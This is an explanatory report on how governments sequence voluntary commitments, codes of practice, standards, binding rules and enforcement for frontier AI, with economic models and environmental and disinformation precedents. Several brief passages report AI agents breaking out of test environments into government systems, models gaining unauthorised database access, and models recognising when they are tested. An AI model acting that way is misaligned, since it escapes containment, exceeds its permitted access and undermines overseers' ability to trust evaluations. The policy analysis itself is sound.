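# How governments sequence voluntary commitments and mandatory rules for frontier AI

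## The tools of frontier AI oversight and the orders they come in

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a spam filter, which does one job, a general-purpose model can draft a contract, write computer code, answer questions in chemistry and, once a developer connects it to other programs, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers train such a model by running very large datasets through specialised chips for weeks or months, and then refine its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

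Few companies can pay that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave examples of frontier models as of March 2025 from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. All eight companies are American or Chinese. The list of companies has stayed more current than the list of models. Anthropic's entry was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by September 2026 the company had reached Claude Mythos 5.1. Most other governments are in an awkward position because the companies they want to oversee are based abroad. *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) made this point about Britain.

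Governments' plans for frontier models centre on rarer and larger harms than fraud or lost jobs, though governments worry about those too. The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose models in their operations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) adds that models have since exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also rates the evidence on cyberattacks as strong.

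Many fear that a model could guide a novice through biological or chemical weapons work that once took an expert. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out. By August 2026, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), multiple developers reported that their tests no longer ruled out a "high" risk of biological misuse. These results do not show that the risk is high, and nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work still limits misuse.

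Loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops at December 2025, judged that systems then lacked the capabilities for this. In November 2026, the Commons committee recorded that AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems that year. These containment failures fall short of the definition because people could still step in, but they make the scenario less hypothetical.

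### The five tools

A **voluntary commitment** is a public promise by a company to a government that no AI-specific law obliges it to make or keep. Companies and officials write it together, usually within weeks or months. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to build a way of measuring models' cyber skills and called for a voluntary framework for developers. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were at the White House nine weeks later to discuss the rules. A company that ignores its promise may still violate general consumer law if it made a false public claim. It also risks embarrassment, worse relations with officials and a binding rule. Governments use the prospect of a binding rule, or legislative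 threat, to obtain voluntary action. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made such a threat in the summer of 2026, when he left open the possibility of a law if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*).

A **code of practice** is a written set of measures that companies may sign, and a regulator sometimes accepts it as a way to show compliance with a law. Independent experts often draft the code, while companies, academics and campaigners comment on drafts. The European Union's code for general-purpose models took about ten months, from autumn 2024 to July 2025. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the underlying law and prove its compliance some other way. If there is no underlying law, the code is a voluntary commitment shared by the companies that sign it.

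A **technical standard** is a specification, agreed in a standards body, of how to meet or test a requirement. Committees of engineers, many of them employed by companies, write standards by consensus, which commonly takes three years. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support its AI law, and three years later they were unfinished. Jordamøn (2026), in the newsletter article *LLMs on Lockdown*, gives this as the reason the EU decided to postpone part of the law. Ignoring a standard carries no penalty unless a law or a customer's contract refers to it.

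A **binding rule** is a legal duty that a public authority or court can enforce. Legislatures write most of them, and a president or minister can write some under powers granted by a legislature. The time they take to enact varies. The EU AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while California's governor vetoed one frontier AI bill in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. A company that breaks a binding rule usually faces a fine.

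An **enforcement power** legally allows an authority to find breaches of a legal duty and act on them, for example by demanding documents, inspecting a model, imposing a fine or ordering a company to stop. The legislature normally grants the power in the same statute as the duty, but the power often starts later because the authority first has to hire inspectors and write procedures. A company that defies an order commits a second offence and can eventually lose access to the market.

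### Start dates and thresholds

Lawmakers have two ways to delay a law they have already passed. A **phase-in** applies parts of one law on different dates. In the EU, duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, while duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are now due to start in December 2027 or August 2028. During a **grace period**, a duty already applies but penalties or enforcement powers do not. Makers of general-purpose models in Europe had a grace period until August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over them. A company has no duty to comply before a phase-in date, but it can be in breach during a grace period even though it goes unpunished.

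Lawmakers must also decide which models a rule covers. Most have used a **compute threshold**, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The amount is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on two numbers. The EU presumes that a model belongs to its top category above 10^25 FLOP, and California's law starts at 10^26. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second, so they would pass 10^25 in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days.

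Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after training and from extra computation while a model is answering, and a count of training operations leaves out that extra computation entirely. Bommasani and colleagues accept thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to keep the ability to change both the number and what it measures. Under the June 2026 White House order, officials instead set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" by a classified test of cyber capability. This is a more direct measure of danger, but a company cannot tell from public information whether its model is covered.

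### One requirement in five forms

One requirement is to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Evaluators might check whether the model can break into a copy of a real computer network, or ask it questions that someone trying to build a weapon would get stuck on and compare its answers with an expert's.

When testing before release is a voluntary commitment, it depends on the company's continuing consent. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has similar arrangements. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, which Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* describes as a first for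 a major model. AISI could not compel Anthropic to submit the model because AISI is not a regulator.

A code of practice makes the requirement to evaluate models more specific. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code agree to evaluate each systemic-risk model (the EU AI Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, which carry extra safety duties) against a set of named risks. They also agree to send the results to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. They still choose most of the evaluation method.

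A technical standard would specify which tasks to test, how many attempts to allow, how hard testers must try to draw out the model's best performance, and what score counts as dangerous. Frontier AI has no settled standard of this kind. The White House accord of September 2026 asks companies to bring in outside evaluators, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no single testing method. Evidence to the Commons committee, which the Society for Computers & Law summarised in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, showed developers applying different safety thresholds and judging for themselves whether their models met them, so two companies can both truthfully report that a model passed and mean different things.

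Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it whether or not the company signed the voluntary code of practice. California's milder law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their risk assessments, so it compels disclosure more than any particular test. The law builds on existing practice, since 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

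If an enforcement power backs the requirement, someone other than the developer can act on the result. The Commons committee wants a British regulator that could demand independent verification of a safety claim, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already running. No British authority has these powers over frontier models today.

None of the five forms improves the test itself. A model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what it will do afterwards, and some models can tell when they are being tested. A statute can make a company run a poor test on time and document it, but it does not make the results more reliable.

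### Four orders

Governments have put these tools in four different orders so far.

The United Kingdom began with voluntary commitments and planned to legislate later. It hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and set up a testing institute that relied on companies granting access voluntarily. The government that took office in 2024 promised a law for the most powerful models but had yet to deliver one when Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*. In October 2026 ministers tabled a clause that Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets as letting them inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. A month later the Commons committee still found no legislative framework for frontier AI.

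The European Union legislated first and filled in the details later. The AI Act sets general requirements for developers of the most capable models, and the code of practice describes a detailed way to meet them. Drafters can revise a code faster than legislators can amend a statute, but the obligations may take effect before the code is ready.

A broad AI law took effect in South Korea in January 2026, but the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year. The delay gives companies time to learn the rules and officials time to learn how to apply them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars), which is negligible compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

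The United States federal government moved in the opposite direction, from mandatory rules to voluntary commitments. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which he could do by signing another order because the requirement was not a statute. His own order of June 2026 is voluntary, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The safety accord that six companies signed that September (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) is also voluntary.

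A developer can face several of these sequences at once. While the US federal government relies on voluntary commitments, California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's starts in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Australia has announced mandatory duties, a regulator and penalties, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it has not set a start date or a threshold.

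### Chronology, July 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies give the White House voluntary safety commitments |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul |
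| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California's frontier AI law takes effect |
| 22 January 2026 | South Korea's AI law takes effect |
| 7 May 2026 | EU negotiators agree to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
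| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 10 November 2026 | Australia announces plans for mandatory frontier AI duties |
| End of November 2026 | Britain's prime minister calls for international agreement on four AI guardrails |

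## Why governments begin with voluntary agreements

Britain started with voluntary commitments, as the White House did in 2023. Environment ministries had made similar agreements with factories and carmakers for decades, so most of the theory comes from work on pollution. Delmas and Terlaak (2017), in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, describe arrangements in which firms commit to act and a regulator encourages or supervises them. Firms hope for a lighter regulatory burden, a head start on new skills and something to show their customers, while regulators hope to get results with less confrontation and at lower cost.

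The case for starting with voluntary agreements on frontier AI rests on claims about knowledge, speed, error and competition between countries. A government can accept one claim without the others, and some support binding rules at least as well as voluntary agreements.

### Officials know less than developers

The companies that build frontier models have much of the expertise on them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them much more than other research institutions can, and give them unrestricted access to the models. Many safety techniques also came from these companies. OpenAI, for example, developed the now standard method of refining a model with people's ratings of its answers. Officials who wrote a detailed rule from outside these companies would have to guess at much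 of it. Under a voluntary agreement, they can watch tests, talk to engineers and train their own staff before they put anything into a statute.

Voluntary agreements risk capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A testing body that needs a company's goodwill to get access has a reason not to upset that company. Its staff also see what the company chooses to show them, and may recommend a law that copies what the company already does. Schuett and colleagues want a collaborative relationship between regulators and developers, but warn about capture in the same passage.

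Not knowing which safety measures work is also a reason to compel disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas, with too little public information about how developers acquire data, what safety practices they follow, how they test before release and what happens after release. They recommended requiring developers to publish information and protecting whistleblowers. A legislature can require this disclosure before it knows which safety measures work, so the lack of knowledge is a weaker argument for voluntary commitments than it first appears.

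### Promises are quicker than statutes

Voluntary agreements can be reached faster than laws. The Biden administration met the chief executives of leading AI companies on 4 May 2023 and announced their commitments eleven weeks later, on 21 July. The EU AI Act took more than three years. When developers replace their best models within months, a voluntary commitment can cover the next model, while a law that legislators begin work on at the same time may not apply until several generations later.

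But a quick voluntary agreement can delay legislation. Ministers who have just announced one will want to see whether it works before they spend parliamentary time on a bill, and the companies benefit from every year of delay. Suppose a rule will cost a company 100, and the company discounts future costs at 7% a year. If an agreement postpones the rule by ten years, the present value of that cost falls to about 51. The company can therefore gain from an agreement even if it is sure that the law will eventually come.

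This delay comes from treating a voluntary agreement as a trial that must finish before legislation can begin. A government rarely has to choose between the two at the outset, and it could avoid much of the delay by drafting the bill while the agreement is in force.

### Early rules may be wrong and hard to undo

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments could still change its course, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and businesses depend on it, and changing it is difficult or impossible. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies this problem to AI and adds that nobody has good data on how risky a given development race is while it is under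 way.

Supporters of voluntary agreements stress the first half of the dilemma. A specific rule can target the wrong measure, as when a compute threshold goes out of date, and it can lead companies to treat compliance as box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues think that prescribing particular safety practices too early would probably either leave risk unacceptably high or block good uses of the technology. By contrast, a company and a ministry can quickly revise a voluntary commitment.

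The second half of the dilemma supports acting early. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the history of the internet to argue that early choices about design and governance create lasting path dependencies, which narrow what later governments can do. A voluntary period is one of those early choices, and companies make most of the decisions during it. The technology also spreads while officials learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of language models in secondary schools, which a government might be unable to remove even after learning that they harmed education. Legislators can partly address the risk of error without leaving the field unregulated by writing a broad duty and adding a review clause, which requires the law to be re-examined by a set date.

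### Countries fear losing the industry

Governments want AI companies to invest, hire and launch products in their territory. Ritchie and colleagues trace this concern through British policy. A House of Lords committee warned in 2018 that the country could end up a "passive observer", and the 2021 national strategy aimed to make it a global AI superpower. A 2022 policy paper told regulators to prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens. Britain also has less leverage than its larger rivals because it lacks both America's direct influence over the companies and the EU's power to shape markets. In the United States, a national commission on AI and security recommended cautious regulation in 2021 while urging the country to win a global race.

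How much governments should worry about losing the industry depends on what triggers the rule. A duty on companies that train models in a country gives them a reason to train elsewhere. A duty on companies that sell models there applies to foreign and domestic developers alike, and they can avoid it only by giving up those customers. The EU can rely on this more safely than Britain or Australia because its market is larger. A government that delays rules for fear of losing the industry also gives others a reason to delay, and if all of them wait, the voluntary period never ends.

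Voluntary action can weaken political support for a law even where nobody intends it to. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials, the groups that usually press for environmental rules. Participants learned about firms' voluntary programmes, and the experiments measured how much regulation they then wanted. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, most strongly when every company in the industry had joined. This is a problem for frontier AI because officials like to announce that all the leading developers have signed. People may react differently to a technology they already distrust than they did to environmental issues, but the result suggests that getting every company to sign can do more to prevent a law than making the commitments demanding.

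### The legislative threat

The usual explanation for why a company would agree to anything that costs it money is that it expects something worse if it refuses. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) presents an economic model of negotiation between a polluter and a regulator who both know that legislation may follow.

Simple numbers show how the bargain works. Suppose a binding rule would cost an AI company 100, and the company thinks the rule 40% likely if it refuses to cooperate. Refusing then has an expected cost of 0.4 × 100 = 40. If an agreement would remove the threat, the company will accept voluntary measures costing up to 40. If it thinks the rule is only 10% likely, it will accept measures costing up to 10. In general, it accepts when

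V ≤ p × C

where V is the cost of the voluntary measures, C is the cost of the rule and p is the probability that the company gives to the rule.

The regulator makes a similar calculation. Suppose the rule would bring the public benefits worth 150. If it has a 40% chance of passing, its expected benefit is 60. A company that can choose its own methods, rather than follow an official procedure that fits it badly, might deliver the same 60 at a cost of 30. Any agreement that delivers 60 and costs the company between 30 and 40 then leaves both sides at least as well off as waiting for the legislature. If the chance is only 10%, the public expects 15, which the company can deliver for 7.5, and the company would accept a cost of up to 10, so the two sides can still make a deal, but a much smaller one.

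Segerson and Miceli find that a regulator and a single firm can always reach some agreement, but how much pollution the firm cuts depends on how likely legislation is. In their model, the existence of an agreement is therefore not evidence that its terms are adequate. They also discuss such agreements in a 1998 journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*.

In *Legislative Threats* (2008), the legal scholar Guy Halfteck treated the threat of legislation as a form of regulation in its own right, in which legislators can change how companies behave by credibly preparing a law that they never pass. On this view, a bill that never passed may still have achieved its purpose, but it is hard to tell whether it did without looking at what companies did while it was pending.

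Campaigning for a law takes time and money, and Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, show how firms can make it not worthwhile for citizens. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to citizens and a successful campaign would cost them 30, leaving them 20 ahead. If the industry voluntarily provides 25, the law would add only another 25, which is less than the cost of the campaign. Citizens then don't campaign and end up with 25 instead of 20, while the industry avoids the full rule. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* sets out conditions under which self-regulation benefits somebody and harms nobody in this way, once the costs of political influence are counted.

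The paper also presents empirical evidence. It uses membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and finds that firms cut toxic releases more where the threat increased. This is the direction the theory predicts, though the measure is indirect, since membership may also track other things, such as a wealthier or better educated population.

### When a government rules out legislation

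If the government announces that it will not legislate, p falls to zero and the threat of a law can no longer extract anything from the company. The company will still do whatever safety testing it would have done for its own reasons. For example, testing might be worth 5 to it because it keeps business customers happy and lowers the chance of a lawsuit. The company may promise this testing in public, but the promise doesn't lead to any extra testing. The company also has less to lose by breaking its promise later. A government that wants a serious agreement therefore weakens its position if it rules out a law before the negotiation is over.

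The pressure on a company depends on its own estimate of the chance that at least one of the places where it does business will pass a mandatory rule. If two jurisdictions each have an independent 20% chance of passing an equivalent rule, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. If one government refuses to legislate, the company may therefore still face considerable pressure, as long as other governments keep the power to act.

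The American case only partly fits the theory. Six companies signed the September 2026 accord even though President Trump had already ruled out mandatory licensing. The accord's loose testing terms are what one would expect from companies under little threat. But state laws, foreign laws, possible lawsuits and embarrassment after that year's containment failures could also have pushed the companies to sign. The numbers above cannot show which of these motives mattered, because nobody outside a company knows its estimate of p.

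### What the simple model leaves out

Companies can lobby to make a law less likely. If spending 5 on lobbying lowers p from 40% to 20%, the expected cost of refusing an agreement falls by 20, and so does the most a company would spend to comply with one. Economists have added lobbying to the model, with mixed results. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, environmental and industry lobbies compete to influence the legislature, and the resulting agreement still improves welfare and is more efficient than the legal limit on pollution. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) also accounts for the fact that most such agreements do not legally bind the company. The agreement then never reaches the best outcome for society, but it can still be better than the law a heavily lobbied legislature would pass.

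Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, doubts that governments always hold a credible threat. Some public programmes offer firms modest technical help and good publicity, and Lyon argues that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition blocks a tax. For frontier AI, this explanation fits a government that lacks the votes to pass a law and wants to be seen doing something. An outsider could not tell from the signing ceremony whether the government had a credible threat.

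An industry with several companies also has free-riders. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that must meet a joint pollution target to avoid a tax, and find that a sub-group of firms still has an incentive to take part. For example, suppose five companies each expect to lose 40 if the industry misses its target, and meeting the target costs 90 in total. Three companies can meet it by paying 30 each, which is less than the 40 they would otherwise lose. If one of them left, the other two would have to pay 45 each and would give up, so the company that left would lose 40 and is better off staying. The two companies outside the agreement avoid the loss without paying anything, so they do better than the three that take part.

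Frontier AI has few enough companies for a voluntary group to form, but partial participation would not reduce harm proportionally, as it can with a target measured in tonnes. If three developers test their models thoroughly and a fourth releases one that helps people make weapons, the first three developers' testing does not prevent the harm from the fourth's model.

A cautious company has another reason to promise no more than its competitors do. Lyon and Maxwell (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, find that self-regulation may prevent legislation, but if it doesn't, the regulator can demand more from the firms that have shown they can comply. A developer that publishes an unusually strict test before release shows future regulators that the test is affordable.

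### Binding principles first

Schuett and colleagues accept most of the premises about ignorance and error but reject self-regulation. They argue that market pressure will lead developers to spend too little on safety, that the harm could exceed what a developer can pay in compensation, and that democratic governments should have a say over a technology with such wide effects.

Schuett and colleagues distinguish principles from rules. A principle might require a developer to reduce risks to an acceptable level, while a rule might require it to follow a named test protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date sooner. Schuett and colleagues would start with mandatory principles, have regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers meet them, and build regulators' skills as fast as possible. They would add more specific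 rules as good practice became clear. Some requirements, such as the categories of information a developer must report, could be specific from the start.

A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its system is safe enough. Regulators might also work permanently in the developers' offices. The idea is that officials can judge whether an argument is sound even if they could not have invented the safety method themselves.

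Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions on which the recommendation depends: people understand the risks poorly and the risks change fast; many safety practices are immature; developers are best placed to improve them; developers' incentives differ from the public interest; regulators lack expertise and information; regulators can assess practices better than they can write detailed rules; and developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty. If a government disputes one of these, more detailed rules may be preferable. American nuclear regulation began with specific rules from in-house experts and later moved towards principles.

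The assumption about regulators seems the weakest. Judging a safety case is easier than designing one, but it still takes people who could earn a developer's salary instead, and a vague duty enforced by an understaffed regulator could work much like a voluntary promise. Even so, this argument is the strongest reply to the claim that governments must begin with voluntary agreements because they know too little, since a statute can leave open the details they don't yet know.

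### A race in which companies may commit

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy whoever does well. In their model, two teams race to build a dominant AI product. In each round, a team can work safely, which costs money and is slower, or unsafely, which is free and faster. Unsafe work raises the chance of a disaster that wipes out that team's gains.

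In the paper's main example, the race lasts about 100 rounds, the prize is 10,000, safe work costs 1 a round and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. With a 50% chance of disaster, the payoff formulas give two safe teams an average of 51 each per round and two unsafe teams 38.5 each, so the pair does better if both are safe. But an unsafe team racing a safe one earns about 76, while the safe team earns 0.6, so each team is tempted to work unsafely and unsafe work spreads.

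This conflict exists only when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. At higher risks, teams choose safety without a regulator's intervention. When the risk is lower, the two teams jointly earn more by taking risks, so a regulator who punishes all unsafe work makes them worse off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator who knew the true risk could punish unsafe work only when the risk fell in the middle range, but nobody knows the true risk early in a technology's life.

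Their solution is to let teams choose whether to commit to safety, and to punish only those that commit and then cheat. Either the other team or an outside institution can punish a cheat by slowing it down. When risk is low, most teams decline to commit and openly take risks. When risk is in the lower part of the middle range, teams that commit, keep their word and punish cheats become the most common. When risk is high, teams work safely whether or not they commit. The option to commit therefore gives good results at every level of risk, without anyone having to measure the risk.

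In the paper's model, teams choose whether to enter an agreement, but those that enter can be punished for breaking it. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, teams that promised safety and never intended to deliver it survived in the population. Most commitments to governments carry no penalty for a breach. Despite its title, the paper therefore offers more support for a contract, or for a code that a regulator can enforce against those who sign, than for the kind of voluntary commitments AI companies have made.

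The model also leaves out harm to the public. In a disaster, only the careless team suffers, by losing its winnings, so "collectively preferred" means preferred by the two racers as a group. If a failed frontier AI system could harm millions of people outside the race, the range in which risk-taking is good for everyone would be smaller than 0 to 33%, and perhaps very small.

### How fast society should adopt a risky technology

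Acemoglu and Lensman come closest to reversing the usual order of voluntary commitments first and mandatory rules later. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

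Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely, so it is best for society to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In the paper's example, people initially see a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

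When potential damage is large, a better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth also increases the damage from a disaster, while a short delay gives up little of a benefit that will keep growing for a long time. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth favours faster adoption.

Private firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate the tax that would correct this for each sector:

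τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector is stuck. δ and γ are the damage to society and to the firm relative to output, Q is the technology's quality, g is its growth rate, and ρ is the discount rate. If the damage is four times the sector's output and the firm bears half of it, the starting tax at the slower growth rate is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 / 0.014, or about 71% of output. At the faster rate, the tax is five times output, which amounts to a ban.

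Regulators may not know enough to set a tax for each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman show that regulators can still improve on doing nothing by prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, while leaving the other sectors unrestricted. In this sequence, the government starts with a binding restriction and relaxes it as it learns more about the risk.

The model also shows that a short voluntary trial may reveal little about the risk. If the initial belief in disaster is 20%, two quiet years lower it only to about 18%, and twenty quiet years lower it to about 8%. Two years without a catastrophe therefore give a government hardly any evidence that promises are enough.

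All of this assumes that learning happens at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that regulators may learn about harms mainly from real use, so faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner. That is plausible for faulty medical advice, where mistakes are frequent and each does limited harm. Faster adoption is much less attractive when the risk is biological weapons, because regulators could get their first clear evidence from a disaster. Both papers also deal with the use of AI across the economy. Rules on training or testing frontier models apply earlier, and neither paper models when those rules should start.

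### The American 33/50 programme

Three older agreements show what happened after companies made voluntary commitments. In February 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join its 33/50 programme and cut their releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals. The goals were to cut these from 1988 levels by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. The EPA told companies that it would neither treat those that joined more leniently nor scrutinise those that refused more closely. About 1,300 joined, a minority of those invited. Total releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule.

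The dispute is over how much of that fall the programme caused. The baseline year was three years before the launch, so the total included cuts that companies had already made. Firms outside the programme also cut their releases. Two of the chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and governments were already phasing them out under other rules. Companies that planned to clean up anyway also had the most reason to sign.

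Economists who tried to correct for these problems disagreed. Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical companies and found that joining the programme reduced releases. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found no reduction in several industries. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) concluded that participating firms' releases had mostly continued an existing decline. The later studies are more convincing because they deal directly with the earlier trend and the overlapping rules, and they suggest that the programme had a small effect at best. The threat of regulation may also explain the decline, since Maxwell and colleagues found that toxic releases fell faster when that threat was greater.

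Frontier AI has the same problem of companies choosing whether to join. When a developer that already tests its models promises to test them, the promise appears to succeed. But the chemical companies were working under a 1986 law that required factories to report their toxic releases every year. Without those reports, the EPA would have had no baseline and economists could not have debated whether the voluntary target worked. The binding duty to disclose came before that target, whereas in frontier AI the voluntary commitments have mostly come first. Frontier AI also has no common unit, like a pound of toluene, that can be added up across companies.

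### The European carmakers' agreement

In 1998, the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that the average new car its members sold in the EU would emit no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. The Japanese and Korean associations made the same promise for 2009. The Commission said it would propose a law if the industry failed.

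Emissions fell, but the Commission concluded in February 2007 that the industry would miss the target. In 2008 the average new car still emitted about 154 grams, which meant manufacturers had delivered roughly 70% of the promised cut. Parliament and Council adopted a regulation in April 2009, eleven years after the promise. It set a fleet average of 130 grams, covering 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them by 2015. A manufacturer three grams over its limit would initially pay €45 for each car.

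The fleet average dropped below 130 grams in 2013 and reached about 120 in 2015. On the official test, emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year under the voluntary commitment and almost 5 grams a year from 2008 to 2015. Besides the law, a recession, high fuel prices and national taxes contributed by pushing buyers towards smaller cars. The binding rule made companies perform better on the test, but the test was poor, and part of the improvement did not carry over to the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between official and real-world emissions grew from under 10% in 2001 to around 40% in 2015.

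The legislative-threat model explains the early years fairly well. The Commission's threat to legislate was credible enough to produce a promise, but it depended on the industry missing its target, which would be officially established only about a decade later. Missing the target carried no penalty in the meantime. The promise also applied to the association's average, so no single manufacturer was responsible for missing it.

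As in frontier AI, a few large companies knew much more than officials did, and governments worried about the health of a prized industry. But the carmakers had promised to meet a single number by a set date, and anyone could check the result against an agreed test. That made the failure obvious and the law easier to pass. If a government relies on a promise to test AI models "appropriately", there may never be a point when everyone agrees that the promise has failed. Eleven years would also be too long to wait, because leading AI models are out of date within a year.

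### The European disinformation code

The closest of the three precedents involves some of the same companies. In April 2018, the Commission asked online platforms to agree on measures against disinformation and said it might turn to regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed a code of practice that October. They promised, among other things, to make political advertising more transparent, close fake accounts and cut off advertising income to sites that spread false stories, and they reported on their own progress.

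The Commission's assessment in September 2020 found that platforms applied the code unevenly, defined its terms differently and provided too little data for anyone to judge its effect. Three months later, the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, a binding law for online platforms. Negotiators reached a deal on that law in April 2022, and in June, 34 signatories accepted a stronger code with 44 commitments and 128 measures. The timing fits well with the idea that the threat of regulation leads companies to make voluntary commitments, since they agreed to the most detailed ones once the law was almost certain.

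Twitter left the code in May 2023 without penalty. In February 2025, the Commission and the national regulators recognised the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, with effect from 1 July 2025. From then on, almost seven years after the first promise, signatories had to let outside auditors check each year whether they kept their commitments. The Commission could also count compliance as one sign that a platform was meeting its legal duty to reduce risks.

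Even after recognition, companies could choose whether to sign the code and which of its commitments to accept. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not add the fact-checks that the code envisaged to search results or YouTube videos. The companies' reporting became easier to check, but there is little evidence on whether the code reduced the amount of disinformation that Europeans see.

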